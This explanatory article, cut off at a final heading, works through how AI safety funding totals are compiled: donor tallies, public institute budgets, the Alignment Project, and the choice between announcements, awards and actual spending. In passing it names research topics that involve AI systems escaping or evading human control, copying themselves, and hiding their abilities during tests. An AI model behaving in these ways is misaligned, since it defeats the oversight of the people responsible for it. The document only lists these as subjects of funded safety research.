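# Counting government and academic research funding in AI safety totals

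## Who pays for AI safety work and what the published totals include

AI safety is the field concerned with preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI). The term can cover almost any unwanted effect of AI, including biased decisions and loss of privacy, or only work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, such as systems that escape human control or help people build weapons capable of mass killing. This narrower work includes policy work as well as technical research on making models follow their users' intentions, understanding what goes on inside them and testing them for dangerous abilities. Most philanthropic counts of the field's funding use the narrow sense. Governments more often speak of "trustworthy AI", meaning AI that is reliable, secure, explainable, privacy-preserving and fair, among other things, which only partly overlaps with AI safety.

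Philanthropic donors, governments, universities and companies all pay for AI safety work. Donors have done so longest, and the largest is Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Governments have paid on a large scale only since about 2023. Universities pay for salaries, buildings and doctoral places, though many of their safety groups depend on grants from the donors. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic employ their own safety researchers. Stephen McAleese, who has tallied AI safety funding since 2023, once estimated that four firms spent about $32 million a year on this in-house work, by guessing the size of each safety team and doubling the salaries to cover overheads. He leaves that estimate out of his main table.

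Public money takes three forms, some harder to count than others. The first is funding for AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI systems and do or fund research on their risks. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These bodies are easy to identify, but their budgets pay for civil servants and computing as well as research grants. The second is a research programme aimed at safety, in which a funding agency publishes a call for proposals and universities compete for the money. The text of the call shows what the agency meant to fund. The third is the ordinary university grant on a related subject. A research council might pay a computer scientist to prove that a program behaves as specified, or to explain why an image classifier made a mistake, simply because the project is good computer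 science. These grants aren't labelled AI safety, so an analyst has to find them and decide whether they count. The sums are large enough to affect the totals. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) spends about $1 billion a year on computer science, so if even one per cent of that went to relevant projects, it would come to $10 million.

### The early totals

Counts of AI safety funding have left out ordinary academic research almost from the start. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) added up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, from machine superintelligence. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good, and many early AI safety donors came out of it.) The total was $1.75 million in 2014, when two small institutes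 did nearly all the work. It was $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. These totals excluded near-term AI policy and mainstream computer science on matters like verification and control. The stated reason for excluding the computer science was that its relevance is hard to judge and its budgets are hard to obtain, though according to the document such work might prove relevant.

McAleese cites this count for a figure of about $9 million in 2017, but the document lists $10.5 million for that year, a forecast its author called a very loose guess. For 2019, McAleese reports about $40 million. That figure comes from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, which used Coefficient Giving's grant database to estimate what the effective altruism movement was spending. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a range of $10 million to $50 million for 2020.

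The $9 million and $40 million totals don't measure quite the same thing. The Centre for Effective Altruism included company researchers in its $9 million, at a rough $300,000 each, and tried to record money in the year when the work happened. The $40 million figure for 2019 covers one movement's giving, whoever did the work. The field surely grew between those years, but the two totals can't show by how much.

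### McAleese's table for 2024 and a reader's alternative

McAleese's tally for 2024, completed in January 2025, is the most careful of the yearly tables. He defines AI safety as research on reducing risks from advanced AI, especially existential risks. He excludes work on the labour market, fairness, privacy, ethics and disinformation, which he regards as less neglected. He goes through the grant lists that the main donors publish and picks out the grants that fit. When a donor also supports other causes, he counts only part of its total: $13.2 million of the $19.86 million he found for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and $4 million of the Long-Term Future Fund's $5.4 million. In his yearly chart he also removes Coefficient Giving's donations to the Long-Term Future Fund to avoid counting them twice.

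Before the 2024 data existed, a reader posted a table of projections under the tally and said the projections took no account of uncertainty. The tally and the projections compare as follows, in millions of US dollars.

| Line | What it is | McAleese | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Largest philanthropic funder, then called Open Philanthropy | 63.6 | 80 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds paid for mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype (the reader's line is Tallinn's own giving) | 13.2 | 20 |
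| NSF | US public research agency | 10 | 5 |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | OpenAI's grants to outside researchers | 9.9 | – |
| Future of Life Institute | Nonprofit with a very large cryptocurrency gift | 5 | 30 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Small grants, often to individuals | 4 | 2 |
| AI Safety Fund | Grants from an association of AI companies | 3 | – |
| Manifund | Crowdfunding platform | 1.5 | – |
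| Foundation Model Taskforce | UK government body, forerunner of its AI safety institute | – | 20 |
| AI companies | In-house research | – | 30 |
| Nonlinear Fund and its donors | Small funder of AI risk projects | – | 1 |
| Giving What We Can | Members' charitable donations | – | 1 |
| Other | | 1 | – |
| **Total** | | **111.2** | **189** |

Coefficient Giving supplies 57% of McAleese's total. Public money supplies 9%, all of it in the NSF line. That line is not purely public, because Coefficient Giving had put $5 million into the $20 million programme behind it. The total leaves out AI safety institutes and university grants outside the NSF programme. McAleese guessed that those grants came to about $1 million a year.

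McAleese's total leaves out the institute because he started from donors' grant lists, and a government department doesn't publish one. His definition doesn't explain the omission, since a body set up to deal with the risks of the most powerful models is about as close to his subject as a government gets. He also knew about the British taskforce and described it in the text around his table, including the £100 million that the government announced for it in April 2023. He states the limits on the work he counts with some care, but the choice of funders affects the total at least as much.

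The reader's total is $77.8 million higher than McAleese's, and $50 million of the gap comes from including the taskforce and the companies' in-house research. Another $25 million comes from a guess about the Future of Life Institute. The reader supposed that the institute could turn a cryptocurrency gift of about $600 million into $300 million of cash and spend it over ten years, but added that it would probably spend far less than $30 million in 2024. McAleese's later figure of $5 million supports that doubt, though it is also an estimate, based on the grant programmes the institute had announced. The other differences nearly cancel out. The reader's figure for Coefficient Giving was $16.4 million higher than McAleese's, but the reader left out OpenAI's grants to outside researchers and gave a smaller figure for NSF. Without the companies' own research, the reader's table totals $159 million,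 of which public money makes up 16% and Coefficient Giving half.

The taskforce figure is also somewhat doubtful. The reader entered $20 million, noting that nobody knew over how many years the government would spend the £100 million. At the exchange rate of the time, that spreads the money over about six years. If the government had spent it in two, the figure would have been a little over $60 million, roughly what Coefficient Giving gave in McAleese's count. The reader also listed academia, but gave no figure for it and remarked that it was a separate matter.

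### Counts for 2025 and 2026

The nearest thing to a successor is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the crowdfunding platform last updated on 1 November 2026. It lists thirteen funders' giving in 2025 and expected giving in 2026 but gives no totals. The 2025 figures add up to about $566 million, of which $409 million (72%) came from Coefficient Giving. The 2026 figures add up to about $1.85 billion, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $200 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Some money appears in two rows, as Manifund acknowledges, because Coefficient Giving funds one of the other grantmakers and another makes grants through Manifund itself.

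Manifund's 2025 figure of $409 million for Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, is more than six times the $63.6 million in McAleese's table for 2024. Growth probably accounts for most of the increase, but the scope also widened. Manifund added together a $324 million fund for advanced AI and an $85 million fund for global catastrophic risks more generally. It also reports Coefficient Giving's own statement that it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The three defensible figures for 2025 therefore range from $324 million to $409 million, and the $85 million difference is larger than the donor's entire 2024 figure.

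The figures for smaller funders vary in the same way. Manifund lists $35 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, which is all of the fund's giving, although *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* puts the AI share at 86%. The fund's own chart shows $41 million for 2024, about twice the total from which McAleese took his $13.2 million, possibly because the chart includes gifts as well as grants. For Longview, the first version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimated about $350 million for 2026 by doubling the half-year increase in a running total on Longview's website. By November Manifund was using $200 million, a target from a hiring page that Longview had since removed. The difference between these two estimates is larger than McAleese's total for the whole field in 2024.

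The bulletin covers less public money than McAleese's table. It has no government row, and it puts AI Forge, through which NSF and the US defence research agency DARPA pay universities for research on the interpretability, control and robustness of AI, under "Not included". The UK institute appears only because some of the donors contribute to a research fund that it runs. This makes sense in a guide for people who want to apply for money, give it or work in grantmaking, but anyone who used the bulletin's columns to measure the field would count public funding as zero.

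Manifund also runs Trace, a database that tracks $2.8 billion of AI safety funding from more than 700 funders since 2003, according to *Announcing Trace*. The UK institute is the only government body among Trace's listed sources. Manifund warns in the announcement that an AI did most of the sorting of grants into causes, and that some of the totals for funds that report nothing are Manifund's best guesses.

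*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of events and grants from 2005 to mid-2026, itemises $763.6 million in grants. Government bodies in Britain, Canada, the United States, Australia and the European Union account for about $339 million (44%), and Coefficient Giving for $177 million (23%). *A Genealogy of AI Safety* concludes from these figures that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023.

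The conclusion that governments have overtaken donors relies on treating promised money inconsistently. The largest public entry, about $159 million for the UK institute, consists mostly of the £100 million that the government announced for the taskforce. The FTX Future Fund, a donor that collapsed in 2022, pledged about $160 million and paid out $18.7 million, but the dataset lists its pledge separately and leaves it out of the total. The conclusion also doesn't hold for the whole period. The itemised grants of four donors (Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute and the FTX Future Fund) come to about $378 million, compared with $339 million of public money. Coefficient Giving's own yearly totals add up to about $304.5 million, compared with $177 million in itemised grants, and using the higher number would bring the four donors to a little over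 $500 million. If governments did overtake the donors, they did so only in yearly funding since about 2023.

The public share of AI safety funding is zero in one recent count, 9% in another and 44% in a third. The counts differ because their compilers started from different lists of funders and treated government pledges differently. Only one compiler explained at any length which kinds of work were included and excluded. Anyone making such a count has to decide whether to include a government institute's whole budget or only its research spending, whether to include university grants that nobody labelled as AI safety, and in which year to count a pledge of £100 million.

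## What a public funding figure counts: announcements, awards and spending

Most entries on a donor's grant list show the full value of a grant on the day the donor made it. Governments publish four kinds of figure, which can all differ for the same programme in the same year. Suppose the British government promises money to a research programme in July 2025, picks a university's project in February 2026, and reimburses the university for part of a researcher's salary in May 2027. Each pound reimbursed is counted in all four kinds of figure.

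| Measure | Definition | Where the pound appears |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | A sum that a government says it will provide, often over several years | July 2025 |
| Award | The full value of a grant when the funder makes it, usually paid out over several years | February 2026 |
| Appropriation | Money that a legislature has authorised a body to spend in a given year | Fiscal year 2027–28 |
| Outturn | What a body actually spent in a year, as shown in its accounts | Fiscal year 2027–28, in accounts that come out later |

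The appropriation comes after the award here because the British Parliament votes departments' money one year at a time. In the United States, an agency normally needs the appropriation first. A standard NSF grant commits money Congress has already voted, though the university may spend it over the next three to five years.

Official research statistics use the bottom two rows of the table and exclude announcements. They follow the Frascati Manual, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and last revised in 2015, which defines research and development as creative and systematic work that adds to knowledge or finds new uses for it. Statisticians who follow the manual measure government support in two ways. They add up what governments set aside for research in their budgets, which is close to an appropriation. They also ask the organisations that do the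 research what they spent on it during the year, which is outturn as reported by the recipients. The second method avoids double counting, because money that passes through several funders is counted only when it is spent on research.

Neither series has a line for AI safety, but the manual's definition of research still helps in deciding how much of an AI safety institute's budget to include. Inventing a new way to test whether a model can hide its abilities would count as research, while running an established test on one more model mostly wouldn't, and neither would advising ministers. An institute does all of these, so its whole budget overstates its research spending.

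### Turning a published sum into a yearly figure

Five steps take a published sum to a figure that an analyst can set beside a donor's yearly giving.

1. Choose one measure and keep to it. Awards suit a comparison with donors' grant lists. Outturn is better for asking how much work went on in a year. Announcements are a stopgap for when the government has published nothing else.
2. Annualise, which means spreading a multi-year sum over the years in which the recipient spends it.
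3. Align the years. Fiscal years run from April to March in Britain and Canada and from October to September for the US federal government, while many donors report by calendar year. Without monthly figures, calendar 2026 takes a quarter of Britain's 2025–26 figure and three quarters of its 2026–27 figure.
4. Convert currencies at a stated rate with a stated date.
5. Remove money that more than one body reports.

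The formula for the second step is

amount for a year = value of the grant × (days of the grant that fall in that year ÷ total days of the grant).

The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* register lists a C$27 million grant for AI safety research to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity that runs the academic programme of Canada's AI safety institute. The agreement runs from 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029, or 1,605 days. Only 54 of those days fall in 2024, so dividing the money evenly by day puts C$0.9 million in that year. Each year from 2025 to 2028 then gets about C$6.1 million, and the first three months of 2029 get C$1.5 million. A count by award would put the whole C$27 million in 2024.

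Donors' lists need the same treatment. Open Philanthropy, for instance, listed $562,128 "over two years" for research at Northeastern University on the inner workings of language models, which comes to $281,064 a year. This average assumes even spending, which is rare. Projects usually spend less in the first months, while the university is hiring. If the funder cancels the grant halfway, the average also includes money that nobody spent.

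The choice of exchange rate can change a figure by more than the growth an analyst is trying to measure. Open Philanthropy recorded a grant of £10,540 to an Oxford student group as $11,622, or about $1.10 to the pound. At the rate of about $1.34 that OpenAI used for a gift in 2026, the same grant would be worth about $14,100, a fifth more. Analysts can use the exchange rate on the award date or the average rate for each year of spending, as long as they state which.

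Double counting is easiest to see when money passes from one organisation to another. In April 2024 Canada announced C$50 million for AI safety. That November it announced its institute, with C$27 million for the research programme at CIFAR, according to CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024). In July 2025 the government said that the institute would contribute C$1 million, through CIFAR, to a British-led research fund. In February 2026 CIFAR named four projects that would receive C$165,000 each. Each sum appears to come out of the one before it, so adding all four gives C$78.7 million, although the government had promised at most C$50 million. An analyst can count the money where it starts, at the government, or where it ends, with the researchers, but using different methods for different funders will count some of the money twice.

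Co-funding, in which two or more funders pay for one programme, can also lead to double counting, even without a chain of funders. Each partner may report the whole programme as its own, as could happen with the NSF programme to which Coefficient Giving contributed.

### Staff, overheads and gifts of computing

Even after adjusting for year and currency, a public sum may pay for different things from a philanthropic grant of the same size. The largest difference is staff. The AI Security Institute, in *The Alignment Project*, puts its technical staff at over 100, and their salaries come out of its annual budget. A donor's grant list leaves out the donor's own employees. Most of those employees choose and manage grants, whereas many of the institute's staff do research that a donor would pay a nonprofit to do. Removing all the institute's salaries from a comparison would therefore exclude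 research that would count if a nonprofit had done it. It makes more sense to include the salaries of research staff and leave out those of staff who administer grants or write policy, if the accounts separate them.

Universities add indirect costs. The *Eligible expenditure guidance* from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, defines these as costs that support a project without belonging to any one activity in it, such as shared office space or a finance department. Funders cover them in different ways. In the United States, an organisation negotiates a rate with one federal agency, and that rate determines each project's share of the overhead (US Department of Energy, 2024). In Britain, ARIA's *Eligible Expenditure* (2024) let applicants claim 25% of their labour costs plus 5% of their other costs, or work out their own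 figure. The Alignment Project, the British-led fund that Canada joined, has a standard rate of 20% of labour costs.

For a project with £200,000 of salaries and £50,000 of other direct costs, a funder that pays no overhead records a grant of £250,000. The grant is £290,000 at the Alignment Project's standard rate and £302,500 at ARIA's. The largest grant is 21% bigger than the smallest but funds the same research. Foundations often cap overheads below what governments pay, so a pound of public funding probably buys a little less research time, on average, than a pound of philanthropic funding.

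Counting awards can also understate spending. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British universities' research projects, normally pays 80% of a project's full cost, and the university covers the rest. UKRI's *How to include costs in your application* applies the usual 80% to subcontracts as well. The university's 20% is spent on the research but won't appear in a count of awards.

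In-kind contributions, meaning computing, model credits or staff time given instead of money, are the hardest item to value. A cloud company that offers £5 million of credits normally values them at its own prices, which are higher than its cost of supplying the computing. Researchers may not use all the credits, and they can't use them to hire anyone. The best treatment is to list in-kind contributions separately, valued at what the recipients used, but analysts rarely have that number, so they either enter the offer in full or leave it out. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* bars applicants from claiming contributions in kind as a cost, which avoids part of the problem within the institute's own grants.

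### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project raises nearly all these difficulties. Led by the UK's AI Security Institute, it funds research on AI alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend and keeping them under human control. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the project's backing at "over £15 million" when it launched on 30 July 2025. The partners included the institute's Canadian counterpart, CIFAR, Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, UKRI and ARIA. On the same day, the Government of Canada (2025) gave the total as C$29 million, or £15.9 million.

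The fund grew by £12 million in February 2026, when OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and three smaller backers joined. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the AI Security Institute gave the new total as £27 million and named the first 60 grant winners, chosen from more than 800 applications. The British government promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but by August the institute said on its website that a similar programme was unlikely that year. The £27 million therefore covers one round of grants and is not a yearly budget.

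Official descriptions of that £27 million also differ on which measure it is. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* described the money as "now available". A minister told Parliament in March that the partners were distributing "up to" that amount, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By August the institute's website gave "over £27 million" as the total awarded in the first round, to over 60 projects. If that is right, the average award is about £450,000, within the advertised range of £50,000 to £1 million. But the site may have relabelled the size of the fund, so the figure needs checking before it is used as a sum of individual grants.

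#### Who pays what

Only three partners' contributions have published amounts. OpenAI committed $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. Canada pledged C$1 million, or about £0.55 million at the rate implied by its press release. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud credits. The announcements give no amount for the UK institute, UKRI, ARIA, Anthropic, Microsoft or Schmidt Sciences.

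It isn't clear whether the total includes Amazon's credits. The launch documents describe grants, computing and venture capital as three forms of support, under a headline figure that might cover one of them or all three. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the AI Security Institute told applicants that £15 million was available to distribute to successful proposals, and in a separate answer described a "substantial compute budget" with Amazon and other providers. That suggests the credits were additional. But the government called the whole project a £15 million fund, and the institute says its awards may combine cash and computing. If the total includes the credits, they make up a third of the launch figure and nearly a fifth of the current one. It is also unclear whether the total includes venture capital, which belongs in a different category anyway because investors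 receive a stake in the company and hope to get their money back.

The published shares limit how much of the £27 million can be public money. Without the contributions from OpenAI and Canada, £20.9 million remains, or £15.9 million if the total includes Amazon's credits. That remainder covers contributions from the UK institute, UKRI, ARIA and the Australian government, as well as Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and several smaller donors and investors. Computer Weekly's *International AI Alignment effort tackles unpredictability* reported the launch sum as "£15m of government funding", which can't be right if any of the private partners put money into it. A tally built from press coverage would count the whole project as public.

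The UK institute's share of the Alignment Project almost certainly comes from its own budget, so adding the whole project to that budget would count the share twice. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, its parent, funds the institute, and the institute's guidance refers to projects it funds directly. One grant winner, the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, names the department as the source of its money. UKRI and ARIA pay from their own budgets, so their shares can be added to the institute's budget, but not to a total that already includes their budgets.

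The partners don't seem to pay everything into a single pot. Each may score applications by its own criteria, and a university's agreement is with whichever funder or funders pay for its project. CIFAR is paying for its four Canadian projects itself, under the research programme that the C$27 million supports. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes awards of C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The total is C$660,000 if none of the four continues and C$1.32 million if all of them do, and neither matches the C$1 million in the headline. The same four projects could be counted three times, in Canada's C$27 million, in CIFAR's list of grants and in the British total. An analyst who collects figures funder by funder might count OpenAI's $7.5 million gift twice, because Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that helps to administer the gift,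 is also on the list of backers.

#### What the project comes to in a year

The length of the grants is uncertain. The institute recommended four to six months for projects it funds directly and six to 24 months for the others. On the original timetable, with decisions in November 2025, much of the institute's own money would have gone out before the fiscal year ended in March 2026. But the institute didn't announce the winners until February, and it normally pays monthly for work already done. One government-funded award, to the ELLIS Institute, runs for two years.

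The table shows, in millions of pounds, how the £27 million is divided among calendar years under different methods. The spread rows assume that every project started on 1 March 2026.

| Method | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both announcements in full | 15 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Announcements, with only the increase in 2026 | 15 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Awards in full when announced | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
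| Awards spread over 12 months | 0 | 22.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Awards spread over 24 months | 0 | 11.3 | 13.5 | 2.3 |
| Spread over 24 months, without £5 million of credits | 0 | 9.2 | 11.0 | 1.8 |
| Spread over 24 months, OpenAI's gift only | 0 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 0.5 |

The first row, £42 million, is an error because it counts £15 million twice. The other rows range from £2.3 million to £27 million for 2026, and the right one depends on the purpose. A comparison with a donor's list of new grants should use the full awards, preferably with the computing credits on a separate line. An estimate of how much research the project paid for in 2026 should use one of the 24-month rows, though even those are probably a little high for the first year because of arrears and slow hiring. The last row is for adding the project to a total that already includes the budgets of the UK institute, UKRI, ARIA and the Canadian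 and Australian programmes. Only private money is new to such a total, and the row is a minimum because OpenAI's is the only private cash with a published amount.

Figures for actual spending (outturn) would replace most of these assumptions. No single set of accounts will contain them all, because the institute lists 16 backers, including itself, and the department's accounts will cover only what the department paid.

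## The budgets of government AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute's budget can be hard to count even though only one government pays for it. Most of the sums that governments publish for their institutes are announcements, often with no stated period, so an analyst can't put them straight into a yearly total. The table covers eight bodies, with four rows for Britain because its government has published four different sums.

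| Institute | Headline sum | Period | Annual equivalent | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, April 2023 | £100m | Not stated | Unknown | Announcement |
| United Kingdom, June 2025 | £240m | Probably 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £60m | Announcement in a spending review |
| United Kingdom, institute's website | £66m | Each fiscal year | £66m | Budget as the institute states it |
| United Kingdom, October 2026 | £120m extra | Not stated | £30m to £120m | Announcement |
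| United States | Up to $10m | Fiscal year 2026 | $10m (about £7.5m) | Appropriation |
| Canada | C$50m | Probably 2024–25 to 2028–29 | C$10m (about £5.5m) | Announcement |
| Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, European Union | – | – | – | Gap |

Only the American row shows money a legislature provided for a particular year, and no row shows actual spending. A dash marks a figure missing from the table and isn't evidence that the government spends or publishes nothing.

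Filling the gaps would take some care, because several of these institutes belong to larger bodies. Japan's is inside a government information-technology agency, South Korea's is in a state electronics laboratory, and Singapore's is a research centre at a university. The hosts' accounts may not list the institutes' costs separately. The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission and also helps enforce the EU's AI law, so its budget would include regulatory work.

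The Canadian row rests on the assumption that the whole C$50 million in funding ends in March 2029, when the C$27 million agreement with CIFAR ends. The funding would then cover five fiscal years at an average of C$10 million a year. More than half of the money goes to CIFAR's programme for outside researchers, so the Canadian institute's budget looks more like a grantmaker's than the British institute's does.

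### Britain: £66 million a year and an extra £120 million

The British government turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Despite the new name, the institute still lists alignment among its research areas. It also studies control, meaning how to oversee systems that may be somewhat misaligned, and whether models can copy themselves or evade human control. Its work on how AI could influence people's views is closer to the disinformation research that McAleese leaves out. On the whole, an analyst who counted the institute under its old name has little reason to exclude it now.

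The UK institute's annual budget is hard to work out. The £100 million announced in April 2023 had no stated period. In June 2025 the government's spending review, which sets departments' budgets several years ahead, gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That was part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, and Highways Magazine reported that the £2 billion covers 2026–27 to 2029–30. Spread evenly over those four years, the institute's share is £60 million a year. But the spending review set day-to-day budgets for only three years, and if the £240 million follows that timetable, the average is £80 million.

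Neither average matches the £66 million per financial year on the institute's website, most likely because the website describes an earlier year. The same page mentions "over £15 million" in grants, which was the size of the Alignment Project before February 2026, so the text probably dates from 2025–26. If so, £66 million is the institute's budget for the last year before the spending review money began, and the £240 million is the evidence for later years.

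The latest addition came in October 2026, when the finance minister, John Healey, previewed the AI measures in his Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes "an additional £120 million investment" in the institute but doesn't give the period it covers. Nor do Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) and *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary from techUK, the technology industry's trade association. The Treasury did give a period for another measure in the package, £23 million "over the next three years" for a body that studies the economics of AI. Without a period for the £120 million, the annual increase in the institute's funding can't be calculated from these sources.

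| If the institute spends the £120m in | Extra per year | Total per year, with £60m from the spending review |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £30m | £90m |
| 2027–28 to 2029–30 | £40m | £100m |
| 2027–28 and 2028–29 | £60m | £120m |
| 2027–28 alone | £120m | £180m |

Three years from April 2027 is the most plausible of these. The Budget came more than halfway through 2026–27, which leaves little time to spend much of the money this year, and the plans for the £2 billion stop in March 2030. This is an inference from the dates, and a budget document could contradict it. Until one appears, it is safest to leave the £120 million out of any total for 2026 and to show later years as a range. Entering the whole sum under 2026, as one would with a donor's new grant, would triple the institute's apparent budget for the year.

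Actual spending figures would settle the matter for past years, but they have become harder to find because the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, no longer exists. According to the UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, the department's responsibilities went in 2026 to a new business and science department, the culture department and the Cabinet Office. The institute's spending up to March 2026 belongs in the old department's accounts, and later spending belongs in the accounts of whichever department now runs it. Departmental accounts don't always show spending for a single directorate, as the institute was, so a yearly series may have to come from answers to parliamentary questions or freedom-of-information requests.

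### The United States: three names and $10 million

The U.S. institute has had three names in about three years. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. A House bill would change the name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation (also CAISI), so a search of budget documents needs to include all four names.

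CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The 2026 figure was a maximum, so NIST could have given the centre less. In the explanatory statement that accompanied the 2026 spending deal, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, Congress directed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement and allowed "up to" $10 million of it for the centre.

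Counting all $55 million of NIST's AI funding gives a figure five and a half times the centre's $10 million. The other $45 million pays for AI research and measurement elsewhere in NIST, much of which probably fits the government's idea of trustworthy AI better than the narrow sense of AI safety. The $10 million is therefore the figure to use for the centre, though it may leave out some costs, such as help from NIST staff paid from other budgets.

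The Associated Press put the centre's $10 million allocation at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. At Reuters's October 2026 exchange rate of £0.7472 to the dollar, that matches the yearly average of £60 million from the 2025 spending review. The allocation is about one-ninth of the £66 million given on the institute's website, and it will be about one-thirteenth of the annual budget if Britain spreads its extra £120 million over three years.

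#### Bills and drafts for 2027

Several larger American figures circulated in 2026, but none of them was money the centre could spend. The one most likely to mislead comes from a House bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that the bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in total. An authorising bill sets up a programme and limits how much Congress may later give it, but the money itself has to come from a separate appropriations act. A tally built from headlines could easily include the $120 million, although Congress had provided none of it.

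Obernolte also proposed raising the figure to $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. The senior Democrat on the committee, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the amendment, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the committee in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". OpenAI also asked for more funding for the centre. The committee advanced the bill with $20 million a year.

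The appropriations bills for 2027 were no further along. The House committee approved its version in May by 32 votes to 28, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's text, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), is dated 12 November and marked as a draft for the committee's own use. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and no separate amount for the centre.

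In the meantime, Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026) reported that Congress had passed a temporary law freezing spending at last year's levels until 11 December. If the freeze applies to the centre in the ordinary way, the centre had about ten weeks of funding for fiscal 2027, or roughly $2 million. The best estimate for calendar 2026 is still $10 million, because the centre's yearly rate stayed the same when the fiscal year changed in October.

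| Figure for the American centre | Status in mid-November 2026 | Use in a total |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10m for fiscal 2026 | Congress provided it | Yes |
| About $2m for 1 October to 11 December 2026 | Congress provided it, at last year's rate | Yes, as part of fiscal 2027 |
| $20m a year for 2027 to 2032 | A House committee approved the bill | No |
| $100m a year | The sponsor withdrew the amendment | No |
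| 2027 appropriations | House committee bill and Senate draft | No, until the two chambers agree |

### Whether testing belongs in a research total

Both institutes spend much of their money on things other than grants. The British one tests leading models before and after their release, advises ministers and allied governments, and does its own research. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which other budgets pay for. Many researchers share these facilities, so the fair addition to the institute's £66 million would be the value of the computing it uses, not their full cost.

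The American centre is mainly a testing body. The 2026 spending deal directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities, as well as foreign models, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. Some of that work serves safety, but some, such as measuring how far a Chinese model lags behind an American one, is closer to trade policy. An analyst using the narrow sense could reasonably leave that part out if the centre's accounts listed it separately.

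Testing can reasonably be left out of a research total, since routine tests mostly fall outside the Frascati Manual's definition of research. The Associated Press compares AI testing with the work of the American road-safety agency, whose staff crash cars, analyse the data, share it with the public and set standards. That work saves lives, but few people would count the agency's whole crash-test budget as research on car safety. Research is also more useful to a field when other people can read it, and the American centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform, which members of Congress were questioning by August.

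Engineers know what a car crash test should measure, but nobody yet knows what to measure in tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out many steps of a task without human prompting. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who co-wrote a paper on evaluating agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent booking a flight. Older methods checked only whether it had booked the right flight, so an agent that made a serious mistake on the way would still pass. An institute that tests agents has to work out how to record and judge all the steps, which is research by any definition. The British institute also gives away software for running such tests, including a tool called Inspect, which other researchers can build on.

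A total for AI safety funding should include an institute's testing for dangerous abilities, partly because the philanthropic counts include such testing when a donor pays a nonprofit to do it. A total for AI safety research should include only the institute's development of new tests, its other research and its grants.

The published budgets don't separate these activities, so an analyst can only give a range for research spending. If between a quarter and three quarters of the British institute's £66 million were research, the figure would be £16.5 million to £49.5 million. Even the low end is more than twice the American centre's whole allocation, so the British institute would have the larger research budget anywhere in that range.

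### The British package of October 2026

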